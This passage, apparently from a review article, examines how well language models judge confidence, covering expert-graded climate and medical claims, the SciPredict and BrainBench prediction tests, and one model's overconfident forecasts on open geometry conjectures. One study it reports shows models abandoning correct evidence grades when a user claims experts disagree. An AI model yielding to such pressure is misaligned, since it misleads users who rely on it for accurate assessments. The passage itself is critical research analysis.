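Lacombe and colleagues stress that the models were overconfident about low- and medium-confidence statements. GPT-4 correctly rated only 5 of the 50 low-confidence statements. But it underrated the very high ones by about one grade, so its overall average was only 0.08 too high. Part of this pattern comes from the limits of the scale, since random answers would average 1.5 for every grade, which is too high for the lowest grades and too low for the highest. GPT-4's ratings varied too little with the strength of the evidence, much as confidence varies too little with difficulty in the hard-easy effect. Cohere's Command-XL was more broadly overconfident, overrating every grade except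 the highest.

### "Don't Think Twice!"

In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (August 2025), the same researchers tested 14 models on these statements. Bias is a model's mean rating minus the experts' mean, in grades.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search | 89.3 | +0.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with web search | 88.3 | +0.10 |
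| RoBERTa, trained on the dataset | 53.7 | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7 | +0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, best reasoning length | 45.0 | +0.27 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.1 | 0.00 |
| OpenAI o3, using a script | 40.7 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3 70B | 36.2 | +0.44 |
| Gemma 7B | 33.4 | +0.31 |

Without search, no general-purpose model graded half the statements correctly. With 300 statements, the standard error is about 3 points, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over GPT-4, which scored 47.0% two years earlier, could easily be chance. Nearly all the models overrated confidence on average, again especially for the low- and medium-confidence statements. Llama 3 8B also got most of the grades wrong, but its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, so it had no overall bias.

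### Longer reasoning

The study's title refers to an experiment with one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lacombe and colleagues varied its thinking budget, the number of tokens it may use to reason before it answers, from 0 to 24,576. Accuracy was 41.7% without reasoning and peaked at 45.0% at 64 to 192 tokens. It fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, then slowly recovered to 41.7% at the maximum budget. The model's mean confidence rating rose from 6% above the experts' mean without reasoning to 21.3% above it at 384 tokens.

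The researchers repeated the test on 1,053 substances and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has sorted into five groups, from carcinogenic to probably not carcinogenic. Accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to reason, and overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

Lacombe and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning "consistently impairs" calibration, but their climate results don't support a claim that strong. Performance rose by 10 statements out of 300 to its peak and later fell by 28, and the largest reasoning budget did no worse than no reasoning. The most accurate general-purpose model without search was also a reasoning model.

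Other studies have mixed results, though they measure a model's confidence in its own answers. Like Michael and colleagues, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated, but forcing them to reason for longer did not necessarily improve their calibration further. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that models were often better calibrated when they stated their confidence after solving a problem rather than before. On logic problems, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6's expected calibration error rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 afterwards.

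The best reasoning length also depends on the task. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), a model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions rose from 41.4% with 2,000 tokens to 55.6% with 10,000, then fell to 53.1% with 16,000. Longer reasoning may help less with grading climate findings, because a grade depends on how much evidence exists, which a model can't work out by reasoning.

### Search, memory and wording

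Web search nearly doubled accuracy, to 89.3%, and Lacombe and colleagues take this as a sign that models lack evidence more than reasoning ability. A simpler explanation is that the models copied the answers, since the panel's reports are online with the grade printed after each statement, and the study doesn't mention blocking them. The result therefore shows that search helps with findings that experts have already graded, but not that a model can weigh evidence on a new one.

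Models may also have memorised some grades. In the 2023 test, Lacombe and colleagues measured how much a model's mean rating rose when the experts' grade rose by one. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5's mean rating rose by 0.44 on the physical science report, which came out before its knowledge cutoff, and by 0.19 on the two later reports. The reports cover different subjects, which could explain part of this gap. Memorisation is clearly far from complete, or the newer models would have scored much higher without search.

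A model can partly infer the experts' confidence in a statement from its wording. When the researchers gave o3 all 300 statements at once, it wrote a short program that looked for particular words, such as "suggest" for medium confidence. The program scored 40.7%, better than seven of the language models. RoBERTa, a small text classifier from 2019, predates the reports, but after training on the rest of the dataset it beat every model without search. A score in the forties is therefore weak evidence that a model knows the state of the research.

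A fairer test would use new statements and restrict search to older sources. The panel's next physical science report could supply the statements. Expert review of its first draft was due to run from August to October 2026 (IPCC, 2026).

A model that grades findings correctly may not reflect those grades in its other answers. It could correctly rate the cyclone statement "low" and still describe the trend as established when an engineer asks about storms. The dataset tests only the grading. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines the related problem of language models changing the certainty of scientific findings when they rewrite them.

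### The same idea with other assessments

Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, used 770 graded claims from the US National Climate Assessment and 19 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They read the probability the model assigned to each of four grades and scored it with the ranked probability score, which penalizes distant errors more than near ones:

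RPS = Σₖ (Pₖ − Oₖ)², for k = 1, 2, 3

Pₖ is the total probability the model gives to the lowest k grades, and Oₖ is 1 if the experts' grade is among those k grades and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. For the cyclone statement, a model that gave all its probability to "medium" would score 1, one that gave it all to "very high" would score 3, and one that gave 40% to "low", 40% to "medium" and 20% to "high" would score 0.40.

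Mistral-7B chose the right grade from the claim alone 52.9% of the time, slightly less than the 53.9% it would have scored by always answering "high". Adding the assessment's description of the evidence generally improved accuracy. But when the user said that experts disagreed with the correct grade, Mistral's accuracy from the claim alone fell to 4.3%. When the prompt also included the assessment authors' account of their confidence, its accuracy under the same pressure was still only 58.6%. Some models were more likely to give in to the user when the prompt described research gaps without that account.

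*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research. The researchers gave each model the studies behind a review, but not the reviewers' conclusions, and asked whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no difference, or whether the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62.4% of the time.

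Models were more accurate when reviewers were more certain of the evidence. They were least accurate when the correct answer was "uncertain effect", because they tended to choose a definite answer instead. Telling them to consider each study's design and grade its evidence did not remove the problem, and reasoning models were not consistently better. Polzak and colleagues report that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all the studies agreed with the review and 41% of the time when none did. That comparison is partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 also labeled which studies agreed.

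*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) tested how well 22 open models could grade the evidence behind 3,093 medical claims on a four-level scale. The median accuracy was 22.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A simple classifier using the models' internal activations reached about 47%, which Tayebi Arasteh interprets as a sign that the models contain information that their answers don't reflect.

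Two details weaken that interpretation. Nearly half of the test claims were graded "low", so always answering "low" would have scored 48.5%. A classifier that used only the words of the claims also separated the grades better than the one that used the activations (an AUROC of 0.79 against a median of 0.72). The grades are also a poor measure of expert opinion. About 96% of the graded claims came from an automatically maintained database of clinical trials, and their grades reflect each trial's rank for risk of bias. The best-ranked trials were graded "moderate", which a model had no way to predict.

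### How reliable the experts' grades are

An expert confidence grade may never be checked against an outcome, as a forecast of an experiment eventually will be. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that experts underestimate uncertainty from incomplete understanding. A model that disagrees with a grade could therefore be right.

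The panel's grading has also drawn criticism. In *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood notes complaints that authors applied the rules inconsistently in the panel's previous round of reports and that the distinctions between its scales remain unclear. Miersch and Minx argue in *Adapting the GRADE approach to guide the evidence assessment in IPCC reports* that assessments of climate solutions often fall well short of the standards in health research. Miersch, Lamb and colleagues (2026), including Mastrandrea, propose in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* that the grades be based on systematic reviews.

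A model's score can depend on which experts supply the standard. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, the same model judgements on one overall rating matched Cochrane's reviewers 57.5% of the time and a second group of reviewers 65% of the time. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* puts the higher end of reported agreement between human reviewers on such ratings at about 80%. Lacombe and colleagues did not test climate scientists on the climate statements, so it is unclear how far below expert performance a score of 48.7% is.

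## Results of experiments not yet published

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 language models and a group of human experts to predict the outcomes of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The 405 tasks all come from studies that first appeared online after 31 March 2025, and the models had no web search. The tasks count as extrapolated because their answers are meant to have appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

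### How experts built the tasks

For each study, a specialist separated the experimental setup from the results, wrote a question about the outcome and recorded the correct answer. The specialist also listed background knowledge, such as earlier findings, that would help someone predict the outcome. Simulations and purely theoretical studies didn't qualify. Two further rounds of specialists reviewed the tasks, and questions that were ambiguous or gave away the answer were revised or dropped. The work took 7,380 hours and cost $336,000, or about 18 hours and $830 per task.

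Half the tasks are in biology and a quarter each in physics and chemistry. Multiple-choice questions with three or four options make up 40%. Another 32% require an answer in words, which a language model grades against criteria written by experts. The remaining 28% require a number, which is correct if it falls within an accepted range.

One of the numerical tasks concerns electro-optic modulators, chips that use a voltage to control the brightness of a light beam. Engineers made one from lithium tantalate and one from lithium niobate. They set each chip to the middle of its working range, shone a laser of constant power through it and monitored the output for 16 minutes. The task is to estimate how far, in decibels, the output of the niobate chip drifted. The answer is about 8 dB, a roughly sixfold change in brightness. The study reported no measurement error, so any answer from 7.2 to 8.8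 dB counts as correct.

The background note for this task explains that stronger light makes niobate modulators less stable. Anyone who knows this can predict that the chip will drift, but not by how much. An answer of 6 dB would get the effect right and still count as wrong. Because the task asks for a single number instead of a range, a model can express doubt only through three ratings from 1 to 5:

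- Confidence is how sure the model is that its answer is correct.
- Difficulty is how hard the outcome is to predict from the information given.
- Feasibility is how far reasoning alone could predict the outcome, from 1 (impossible without the experiment) to 5 (very feasible).

Unlike confidence, which applies to a particular answer, difficulty and feasibility are properties of the question. A physicist might rate the modulator task low on feasibility because the size of the drift probably depends on details of the individual chip.

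A separate group of experts, about three-quarters of whom had doctorates, answered the same questions and gave the same ratings. Each question went to an expert in a related field.

### Accuracy

Without the background notes, the models' accuracy ranged from 14.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 25.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. The experts got 82 of the 405 questions right, or 20.2%. The standard error is about 2 points, which makes many of the models indistinguishable from the experts in accuracy.

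The experts scored 27% on multiple-choice questions, 22% on questions answered in words and 9% on numerical ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 36%, 22% and 13%. Guessing among four options with one correct answer would score 25%, so the experts did little better than chance on the multiple-choice questions overall.

The models were usually more confident than the experts. Gemini 3 Pro's mean confidence rating was 4.42, and the experts' was 2.98. Claude Opus 4.5 was almost as accurate as Gemini, at 23.1%, but its mean rating was only 3.32.

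### Which ratings predicted success

Sehwag and colleagues report that the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% to about 80% as their feasibility rating increased, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. The table compares the experts with Claude Opus 4.5, without background notes. The numbers in brackets are question counts, averaged over three runs for the model's own ratings.

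| Rating | Experts' accuracy by their feasibility rating (%) | Experts' accuracy by their confidence rating (%) | Claude's accuracy by its own feasibility rating (%) | Claude's accuracy by the experts' feasibility rating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 (65) | 12.0 (50) | 4.8 (10) | 12.3 (65) |
| 2 | 5.9 (135) | 12.5 (96) | 21.3 (207) | 19.0 (135) |
| 3 | 12.2 (49) | 17.4 (92) | not used | 15.0 (49) |
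| 4 | 27.1 (107) | 28.6 (147) | 28.4 (160) | 27.1 (107) |
| 5 | 75.5 (49) | 30.0 (20) | 13.6 (28) | 47.6 (49) |

The figure of about 80% comes from a second round, in which the experts also had the background notes and got 39 of the 49 most feasible questions right. They got 37 right in the first round.

The experts' feasibility ratings also predicted the models' accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 was right on 12% of the questions that experts rated 1 and 48% of those they rated 5. Even the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, rose from 13% to 28%. Before relying on a model's answer, an engineer could ask a specialist whether reasoning alone could settle the question.

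The experts' confidence in their own answers was much less informative. The published counts are enough to calculate an AUROC for each kind of rating. The values for the models would be approximate because their counts are averages over runs.

| Who gave the rating | AUROC of confidence | AUROC of feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
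| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The standard error of the experts' AUROC for confidence is about 0.04, so their confidence ratings were not clearly better than GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 was right on 7.6% of the answers it rated 2 and 24.1% of those it rated 4, so the statement that its accuracy stayed near 20% at every rating is too strong. That statement better fits Gemini 3 Pro, which was right 24.7% of the time at confidence 4 and 26.1% at confidence 5. The experts' large advantage was in judging which outcomes were predictable.

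### What the experts knew

In one published response, an expert answered a question about the STAR experiment, in which physicists collide gold nuclei and count the protons and antiprotons that emerge. The question asked for a ratio that describes how the difference between the two counts varies from collision to collision. The expert answered 0.4, the top of the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40, and rated the task easy and very feasible. One reason the expert gave for these ratings was that an earlier phase of the same experiment had found a value of about 0.4.

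The result was new, but the expert knew of a close precedent. At least in this case, a high feasibility rating meant that the question was close to documented results. A model that could judge this reliably would be useful even if it were no more accurate overall.

But the comparison may have favoured the experts. The expert in this example cited particular figures in earlier papers, which suggests that experts could consult the literature. Sehwag and colleagues blocked web search for the models but don't mention doing so for the experts. An expert who found a similar result, or the study itself, would tend both to answer correctly and to rate the outcome as predictable.

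The experts also seem to have rated feasibility only once, after seeing the background notes. In the published example, the rating comes after both rounds of answers, and both rounds have the same number of questions at each feasibility level. The models rated feasibility separately in each condition, so they had less information than the experts when they made the ratings in the table above.

Pooling may also explain part of the experts' high AUROC of 0.83. Their accuracy was 9% in chemistry, 23% in biology and 26% in physics, and their mean feasibility ratings rose in the same order, from 2.52 to 2.92 to 3.05. Some of the AUROC therefore comes from differences between fields. Differences between individual experts could have the same effect, since the reported percentages are consistent with only 39 experts answering about ten questions each.

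### Ranking and calibration

Sehwag and colleagues call the experts strongly calibrated, but their evidence concerns ranking. A feasibility rating of 5 doesn't correspond to a particular chance that the expert's answer is correct. The confidence scale, from "very low" to "very high", isn't tied to probabilities either.

When the experts had very high confidence, they were right only 30% of the time, so they were overconfident there under almost any conversion of confidence to probabilities. If confidence is converted on an even scale from 0% to 100%, the experts' mean confidence was about 50%, and they were overconfident by about 29 points. On the same scale, Gemini 3 Pro's mean confidence was about 86%, and it was overconfident by about 60 points.

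The top ratings are also based on few answers. The 30% figure is 6 out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 52%. For the 49 questions with the highest feasibility rating, the interval around 75.5% is about 62% to 85%. At the lowest rating, the interval is about 1% to 11%, so the rise with feasibility is real, though its exact size is uncertain.

SciPredict has no set of equally hard familiar questions for comparison, so it can't show how much of the models' overconfidence comes from difficulty alone.

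### The effect of background knowledge

Adding the experts' background notes raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, while their mean confidence hardly changed. Sehwag and colleagues take this as another sign of poor self-assessment, but a gain that small should raise confidence by only about 0.12 on the five-point rating, since each step on the even scale is worth 25 percentage points. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points, which corresponds to 0.09 of a step, and its mean confidence rose by 0.09, from 3.58 to 3.67. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose by 4.3 percentage points, which corresponds to 0.17 of a step, but its mean confidence rose by only 0.05.

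Most models were less accurate when they used background notes they had written themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 22.6% to 19.2% and o3-mini's from 19.8% to 15.0%, yet the mean confidence of both rose slightly. An explanation that a model writes before its prediction therefore does not indicate that the prediction is more reliable.

Missing facts were not the main reason the models predicted poorly. Sehwag and colleagues turned the experts' notes into questions, and the models answered between 72% and 95% of them correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 got 95% right but correctly predicted fewer than a quarter of the experimental outcomes. Most models were also more accurate when the notes repeated facts they already knew than when those facts were left out. The experts gained little from the notes, getting 85 questions right with them and 82 without.

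### Newer models

In April 2026, Scale AI's *SciPredict* leaderboard listed only the 15 models in the paper, and newer models have since replaced all of them. Accuracy on SciPredict correlated moderately (0.46) with accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, and newer models score much higher on that exam. They may well predict experiments better too, but the correlation doesn't show whether their confidence is higher when their predictions are correct.

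Running the same 405 tasks on current models wouldn't be a fair test of prediction, because their training data may include the published results. A fair test would need studies published after each model's training cutoff. The original test may have the same problem, because it used a version of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, more than eight months after the earliest eligible studies. Scale AI says only that the date limit makes contamination less likely, though accuracy of about 20% makes widespread memorisation unlikely.

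### BrainBench

An earlier test, BrainBench, had a more encouraging result. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test, which uses abstracts of studies published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. In each of its 200 main test cases, the task is to distinguish a real abstract from a version in which an expert has changed the result but kept the text coherent.

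The models didn't answer in words. The researchers calculated each abstract's perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

Perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × Σᵢ ln pᵢ ]

where pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to the i-th of N tokens, given the text before it. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a lower value means a less surprising text. The abstract with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice, and the size of the difference serves as its confidence. If the two versions have perplexities of 1.459 and 2.173, the model chooses the first and the difference is 0.714.

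The models averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscience experts. The experts' accuracy rose to 66.2% when Luo and colleagues counted only those in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on each question. A standard check found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts, and the models did no better on studies from early 2023 than on later ones.

Luo and colleagues sorted each model's answers by confidence and divided them into groups of equal size. Accuracy tended to rise with confidence for every model, and for the experts, who rated their own confidence. The paper calls both the models and the experts calibrated, but the models' confidence is a difference in perplexity, which isn't a probability, so this is again a test of ranking. GPT-5.2's confidence ratings on SciPredict would also count as calibrated if a positive relationship between confidence and accuracy were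 enough.

### Why the two tests might differ

The two-way choice is the most visible difference. Guessing scores 50% on average, which makes high accuracy easier to reach but doesn't automatically make confidence more informative, because correct guesses weaken the link between confidence and accuracy.

A model could also choose correctly and confidently without predicting anything about the experiment, because a clumsy alteration would make the false abstract more surprising. Luo and colleagues tested a related possibility by showing the models only the sentences that contained the altered result. Accuracy fell sharply, so the models were also using the background and methods in the rest of the abstract.

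In a follow-up study, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), language models trained on scientific text with the order reversed also did well on BrainBench. The paper concludes that language models are general pattern learners that don't depend on the structure of human language. Success on BrainBench therefore doesn't require reading forward from a method to its likely result, as a scientist would. The experiment doesn't show whether the models rely on patterns in the science or in how scientists write about it, and it doesn't compare perplexity with stated confidence.

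How confidence is measured may matter more. BrainBench uses the model's token probabilities, while SciPredict uses ratings the model states. Sehwag and colleagues chose stated ratings partly because many commercial models' token probabilities aren't available. But Matta and colleagues found that token-based confidence can also rank answers poorly. The kind of model differs too. SciPredict tested models that follow instructions and hold conversations, and Luo and colleagues found that versions trained for conversation were less accurate on BrainBench than their base models.

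Subject area is a less likely explanation. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on SciPredict was 24% in biology, 26% in chemistry and 26% in physics, so biology wasn't unusually predictable. Only 19 of the tasks are in neuroscience, and a model with 20% accuracy would get about four of them right, which is too few to show whether its confidence is more informative in that field.

A direct test could use SciPredict's 162 multiple-choice questions and an open model whose token probabilities are available. For each question with a single correct answer, researchers would keep that answer and one wrong option, then record the model's stated confidence and the probability it assigns to each option. If the probabilities separated correct answers from wrong ones well and the stated confidence didn't, the source of confidence would explain at least part of the contrast. If neither did, the more likely explanation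 would be BrainBench's abstracts or the choice of models. With about 160 questions and half the answers correct, the standard error of each AUROC would be about 0.04, so the test could detect a large difference but not a small one.

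## Open conjectures in mathematics

Unlike the experiments in SciPredict, an open conjecture has no known result to compare with a model's answer. But a model can forecast its own chance of proving or disproving the conjecture, and researchers can score that forecast after the attempt. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues scored such forecasts by ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that applies differential equations to shapes such as soap films.

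### The forecasts and the attempts

On 12 August 2026, the model listed 100 conjectures that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. The researchers asked for 50 little-known problems and 50 somewhat better-known ones, so that the list wouldn't contain only easy ones. The model assigned each problem a probability of success between 0.50 and 0.99 before attempting it. For example, it assigned a probability of 0.85 to settling the conjecture that, of all pentagonal drumheads with the same area, the regular pentagon produces the lowest note.

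The model worked on the problems until 1 September. It could search the literature, run calculations, keep files and divide the work among parallel copies of itself. For each problem it looked for both a proof and a counterexample, and recorded the smallest gap that remained. A solution counted only after a separate copy had checked it.

Every accepted solution also has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Lean's library lacks much of the geometry these problems involve, so the proofs in the final count take some geometric facts as given and prove the rest. Some counterexamples need no such assumptions. One conjecture stated that a certain weighted surface area is below 2 for every convex body in any number of dimensions. For a cube with sides of length 2a in d dimensions, the weighted area is

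2d × e^(−a²/4) × erf(a/2)^(d−1)

where erf is the error function from statistics. With d = 9 and a = 2.4 this comes to about 2.01, so the conjecture is false.

A computer-checked proof is only useful if it proves the right statement, so the researchers had one model translate each Lean statement back into English and another compare the translation with the written problem. This check found mistakes in an early draft, including a missing condition, but it couldn't show whether the written problem was the one mathematicians had meant to ask.

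### Why 87 problems counted

Eight of the 100 problems were already solved when the model made its forecasts. The model had solved two of them itself while preparing the list, including the one about convex bodies. The other six had published solutions, but the list wrongly described five of those as open.

Two more answers relied on mistakes in the problem statements. One problem allowed a parameter to be zero, which made its equation true for every function, and the other left out a technical condition. Khaitan and colleagues removed both problems, along with three entries that weren't clear true-or-false questions. The model solved nine of the remaining 87 problems.

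The exclusions have little effect on the measured overconfidence. On the original list of 100 problems, the model's mean forecast was 62.4% and it solved 13. The ranking result is more sensitive to the exclusions. If the two flawed problems count as solved, the AUROC is 0.660 for the 92 problems that were open in August, compared with 0.714 for the final 87.

### Fifty-four expected, nine solved

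| Forecast | Problems | Mean forecast (%) | Solved | Success rate (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 52.5 | 2 | 4.8 | 48 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 62.1 | 1 | 5.3 | 57 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 72.4 | 3 | 17.6 | 55 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 82.5 | 3 | 37.5 | 45 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 90.0 | 0 | 0.0 | 90 |
| All | 87 | 61.7 | 9 | 10.3 | 51 |

The forecasts add up to about 54 expected solutions, but there were only nine successes. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 5.5% to 18.5%, far below the mean forecast of 61.7%.

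The Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.351. Giving every problem a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, and giving every problem the observed success rate of 10.3% would have scored 0.103 × 0.897, or about 0.092.

In August, nobody knew what share of open problems AI could solve, but a guess near 10% would have been reasonable. In October, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had fully or partly solved 372 of about 4,000 open problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that AI working alone had solved 5 of 49 problems in another collection. The models and problems differ, so the similar rates may be partly a coincidence.

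The model successfully extrapolated beyond published results by solving nine open problems, although the study can't exclude the rediscovery of an obscure result because it doesn't include a uniform literature search for each solution. The forecast failed, however, and this was detectable only because the study counted every attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that AI successes in mathematics are usually reported without the number of failures.

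### Good ranking, bad probabilities

The model's forecasts were more useful for deciding which problems to try first. Its mean forecast was 70% for the problems it solved and 61% for the others. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or above (23.5%) and 5 of the remaining 70 (7.1%), so the success rate was 3.3 times as high in the first group. The result doesn't depend on that threshold, as the ratio would be 4.7 with a threshold of 70%.

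Forecasts can rank problems well and still be badly wrong as probabilities, because ranking depends only on order. Between the lowest band and the 0.80s, the mean forecast rose by 30 percentage points and the success rate by 33. The forecasts rose by about the right amount but started far too high. Subtracting 51 points from every forecast would leave the AUROC at 0.714 and reduce the Brier score from 0.351 to about 0.088. That is only slightly better than the 0.093 from giving every problem a 10% chance, so most of the improvement comes from correcting the average.

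A mathematician who has already decided to spend a month on open problems needs only the order of the model's forecasts to choose among them. Deciding whether to start at all requires the probability of success. Suppose an attempt costs $1,000 and a solution is worth $2,000. At the model's mean forecast, an attempt has an expected value of $1,234 before costs and looks worthwhile. At the actual success rate, the expected value is $207, which is less than the attempt costs.

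*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested how models decide whether to take on programming tasks. Each model was offered nine contracts in a row, with a gain of $1 for success and a loss of $1 for failure. The tasks were chosen so that each model could do about half of them. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose even though it got no better at ranking the tasks by how likely it was to succeed. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even.

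The mathematics study gives much weaker evidence that the forecasts ranked problems well than that they were overconfident. Uninformative forecasts would still place at least four of the nine successes among the 17 highest-rated problems about 7% of the time. Eight of the nine successes were in the little-known half of the list, and the ninth, in the better-known half, had a forecast of 0.50, the lowest value allowed.

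Some of the problems were related, so there is even less independent evidence. One argument solved two problems about magnetic fields on curved spaces, and another solved three about a class of surfaces, so five of the nine successes came from two ideas. Khaitan and colleagues recalculated the AUROC by resampling the problems, keeping related ones together. The 95% interval ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes the 0.5 expected by chance.

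### Problems the model chose itself

The model's choice of problems doesn't explain the gap between its forecasts and its success rate, because calibration is measured separately at each forecast value. If a forecaster's 80% predictions come true 80% of the time, discarding the problems it rated below 50% doesn't change that. Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, rejected questions that models had answered correctly, so its selection depended on the outcome.

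The model may have evaluated many conjectures and selected those for which its estimate happened to be too high. This selection could help explain the overconfidence, but a calibrated forecaster would have corrected for it.

The request for 100 problems may also have inflated some forecasts. About 20 are exactly 0.50, possibly because the model raised lower estimates to reach the threshold. This can't explain the results for the eight problems with forecasts in the 0.80s, well above the threshold. The model solved three of them, and the 95% confidence interval for its success rate, about 14% to 69%, lies below the mean forecast of 82.5%.

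The selection excludes forecasts below 0.50, so the model's calibration in that range is unknown. The model might solve about 10% of the problems to which it gives a 10% chance, or almost none of them. It might also rank a broader set of problems better, because that set would include easy comparisons between promising and hopeless problems.

### Effort and related problems

The chance of success depends on how much effort the model makes, but Khaitan and colleagues didn't fix that effort or report the number of attempts or amount of computation for each problem. The forecasts were for one or two sessions, but the original list allowed several weeks, so it isn't entirely clear what the model was forecasting. If the model worked harder on the problems it rated highly, that would also have made its ranking of the problems look better.

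Adamczewski and Bloom held the effort constant, giving each of five models one attempt and $300 for each of 68 conjectures, most of them posed by Paul Erdős. GPT-5.6 Sol solved none and GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-6 Astra solved three more in further attempts, some with larger budgets, but it solved two of its five conjectures in only one of three attempts. A forecast such as "60% likely to succeed" therefore needs a stated budget and number of attempts. Bloom chose these problems for their difficulty and interest, so the low scores don't show how GPT-5.6 Sol would have done on the geometry problems with $300 for each.

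Four of the problems that the model left open are about polygons. Two concern the lowest note of a pentagonal or hexagonal drumhead, and two concern which pentagonal or hexagonal bar best resists twisting. The model rated all four between 0.75 and 0.85. In November 2026, *The Pólya–Szegő inequalities for polygons* (Wang, 2026) proved all four with one general argument that divides a polygon into pieces and compares each piece with a triangle. If the model had found that argument, it would have solved 13 problems instead of nine.

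Li (2026) used ChatGPT to develop parts of another proof of the drumhead conjectures, *A proof of the polygonal Faber–Krahn inequality*, and to check intermediate estimates. High forecasts for these problems were therefore reasonable as predictions that a proof was within reach, but too high as predictions of what the model would achieve in August.

At least three more of the unsolved problems, each with a forecast of 0.50, have since been settled. *An Exposition of OpenAI's Planar Hot Spots Theorem* (Bañuelos, 2026) explains OpenAI's proof about where the hottest and coldest points of an insulated plate lie. *Uniqueness of free boundary minimal annuli* (2026) proves that only one ring-shaped surface of a certain kind fits inside a ball. *An elementary counterexample to Escobar's Steklov conjecture on the three-ball* (2026) disproves a conjecture about vibrations in curved spaces. Even if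 all seven solutions counted as the model's own, its success rate would be 16 out of 87, or 18%.

### Other models and the effect of difficulty

Khaitan and colleagues tested only one model, so their figures don't show how other models would forecast their success on open conjectures. On other tasks, models are often overconfident before an attempt. All the models that Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated their success on programming tasks, though most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents predicted 77% success on tasks they completed only 22% of the time. That 55-point gap is close to the 51-point gap in the mathematics study, although the agents' tasks didn't require solving an open problem.

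Difficulty alone could therefore account for much of the overconfidence. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared models' forecasts on two sets of computer tasks. On the harder set, every model's forecast fell by less than its success rate did, as in the hard-easy effect. The mathematics study has no equally hard set of solved problems, so it can't separate the effects of difficulty and extrapolation.

### Reductions mistaken for proofs

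Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly treated plausible reductions as proofs. A reduction replaces a problem with another whose solution would settle the first. This is often progress, but the new problem can be as hard as the original.

The model gave its highest forecast, 0.90, to the problem of counting the independent ways to deform a certain surface so that its area shrinks. It reduced the problem to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove in every case. It rated a similar problem 0.85 and reduced it to determining the signs of two explicit quantities. Lean confirms this reduction, but the signs remain unproved. On other problems, numerical calculations gave the expected sign, but the margin shrank to zero as the parameters approached extreme values.

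The same habit may explain why the forecasts ranked problems fairly well. The researchers report that when the model gave a high forecast, it had often identified a structure it could exploit, and several of those problems led to complete proofs. A visible route to a solution makes success more likely, but every step still has to work. If a proof has ten steps and each has an independent 80% chance of working, the proof succeeds only 11% of the time. The researchers collected one forecast per problem, so their results can't show whether the model overrated the individual steps or underestimated how quickly the risks add up.

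## Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Models tend to lower their confidence too little when questions become harder or less familiar. The way developers grade and train them may be part of the reason. Several research teams have tried to correct the problem with further training.

### The incentive to guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Adam Kalai and three co-authors argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring rewards guessing. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point.

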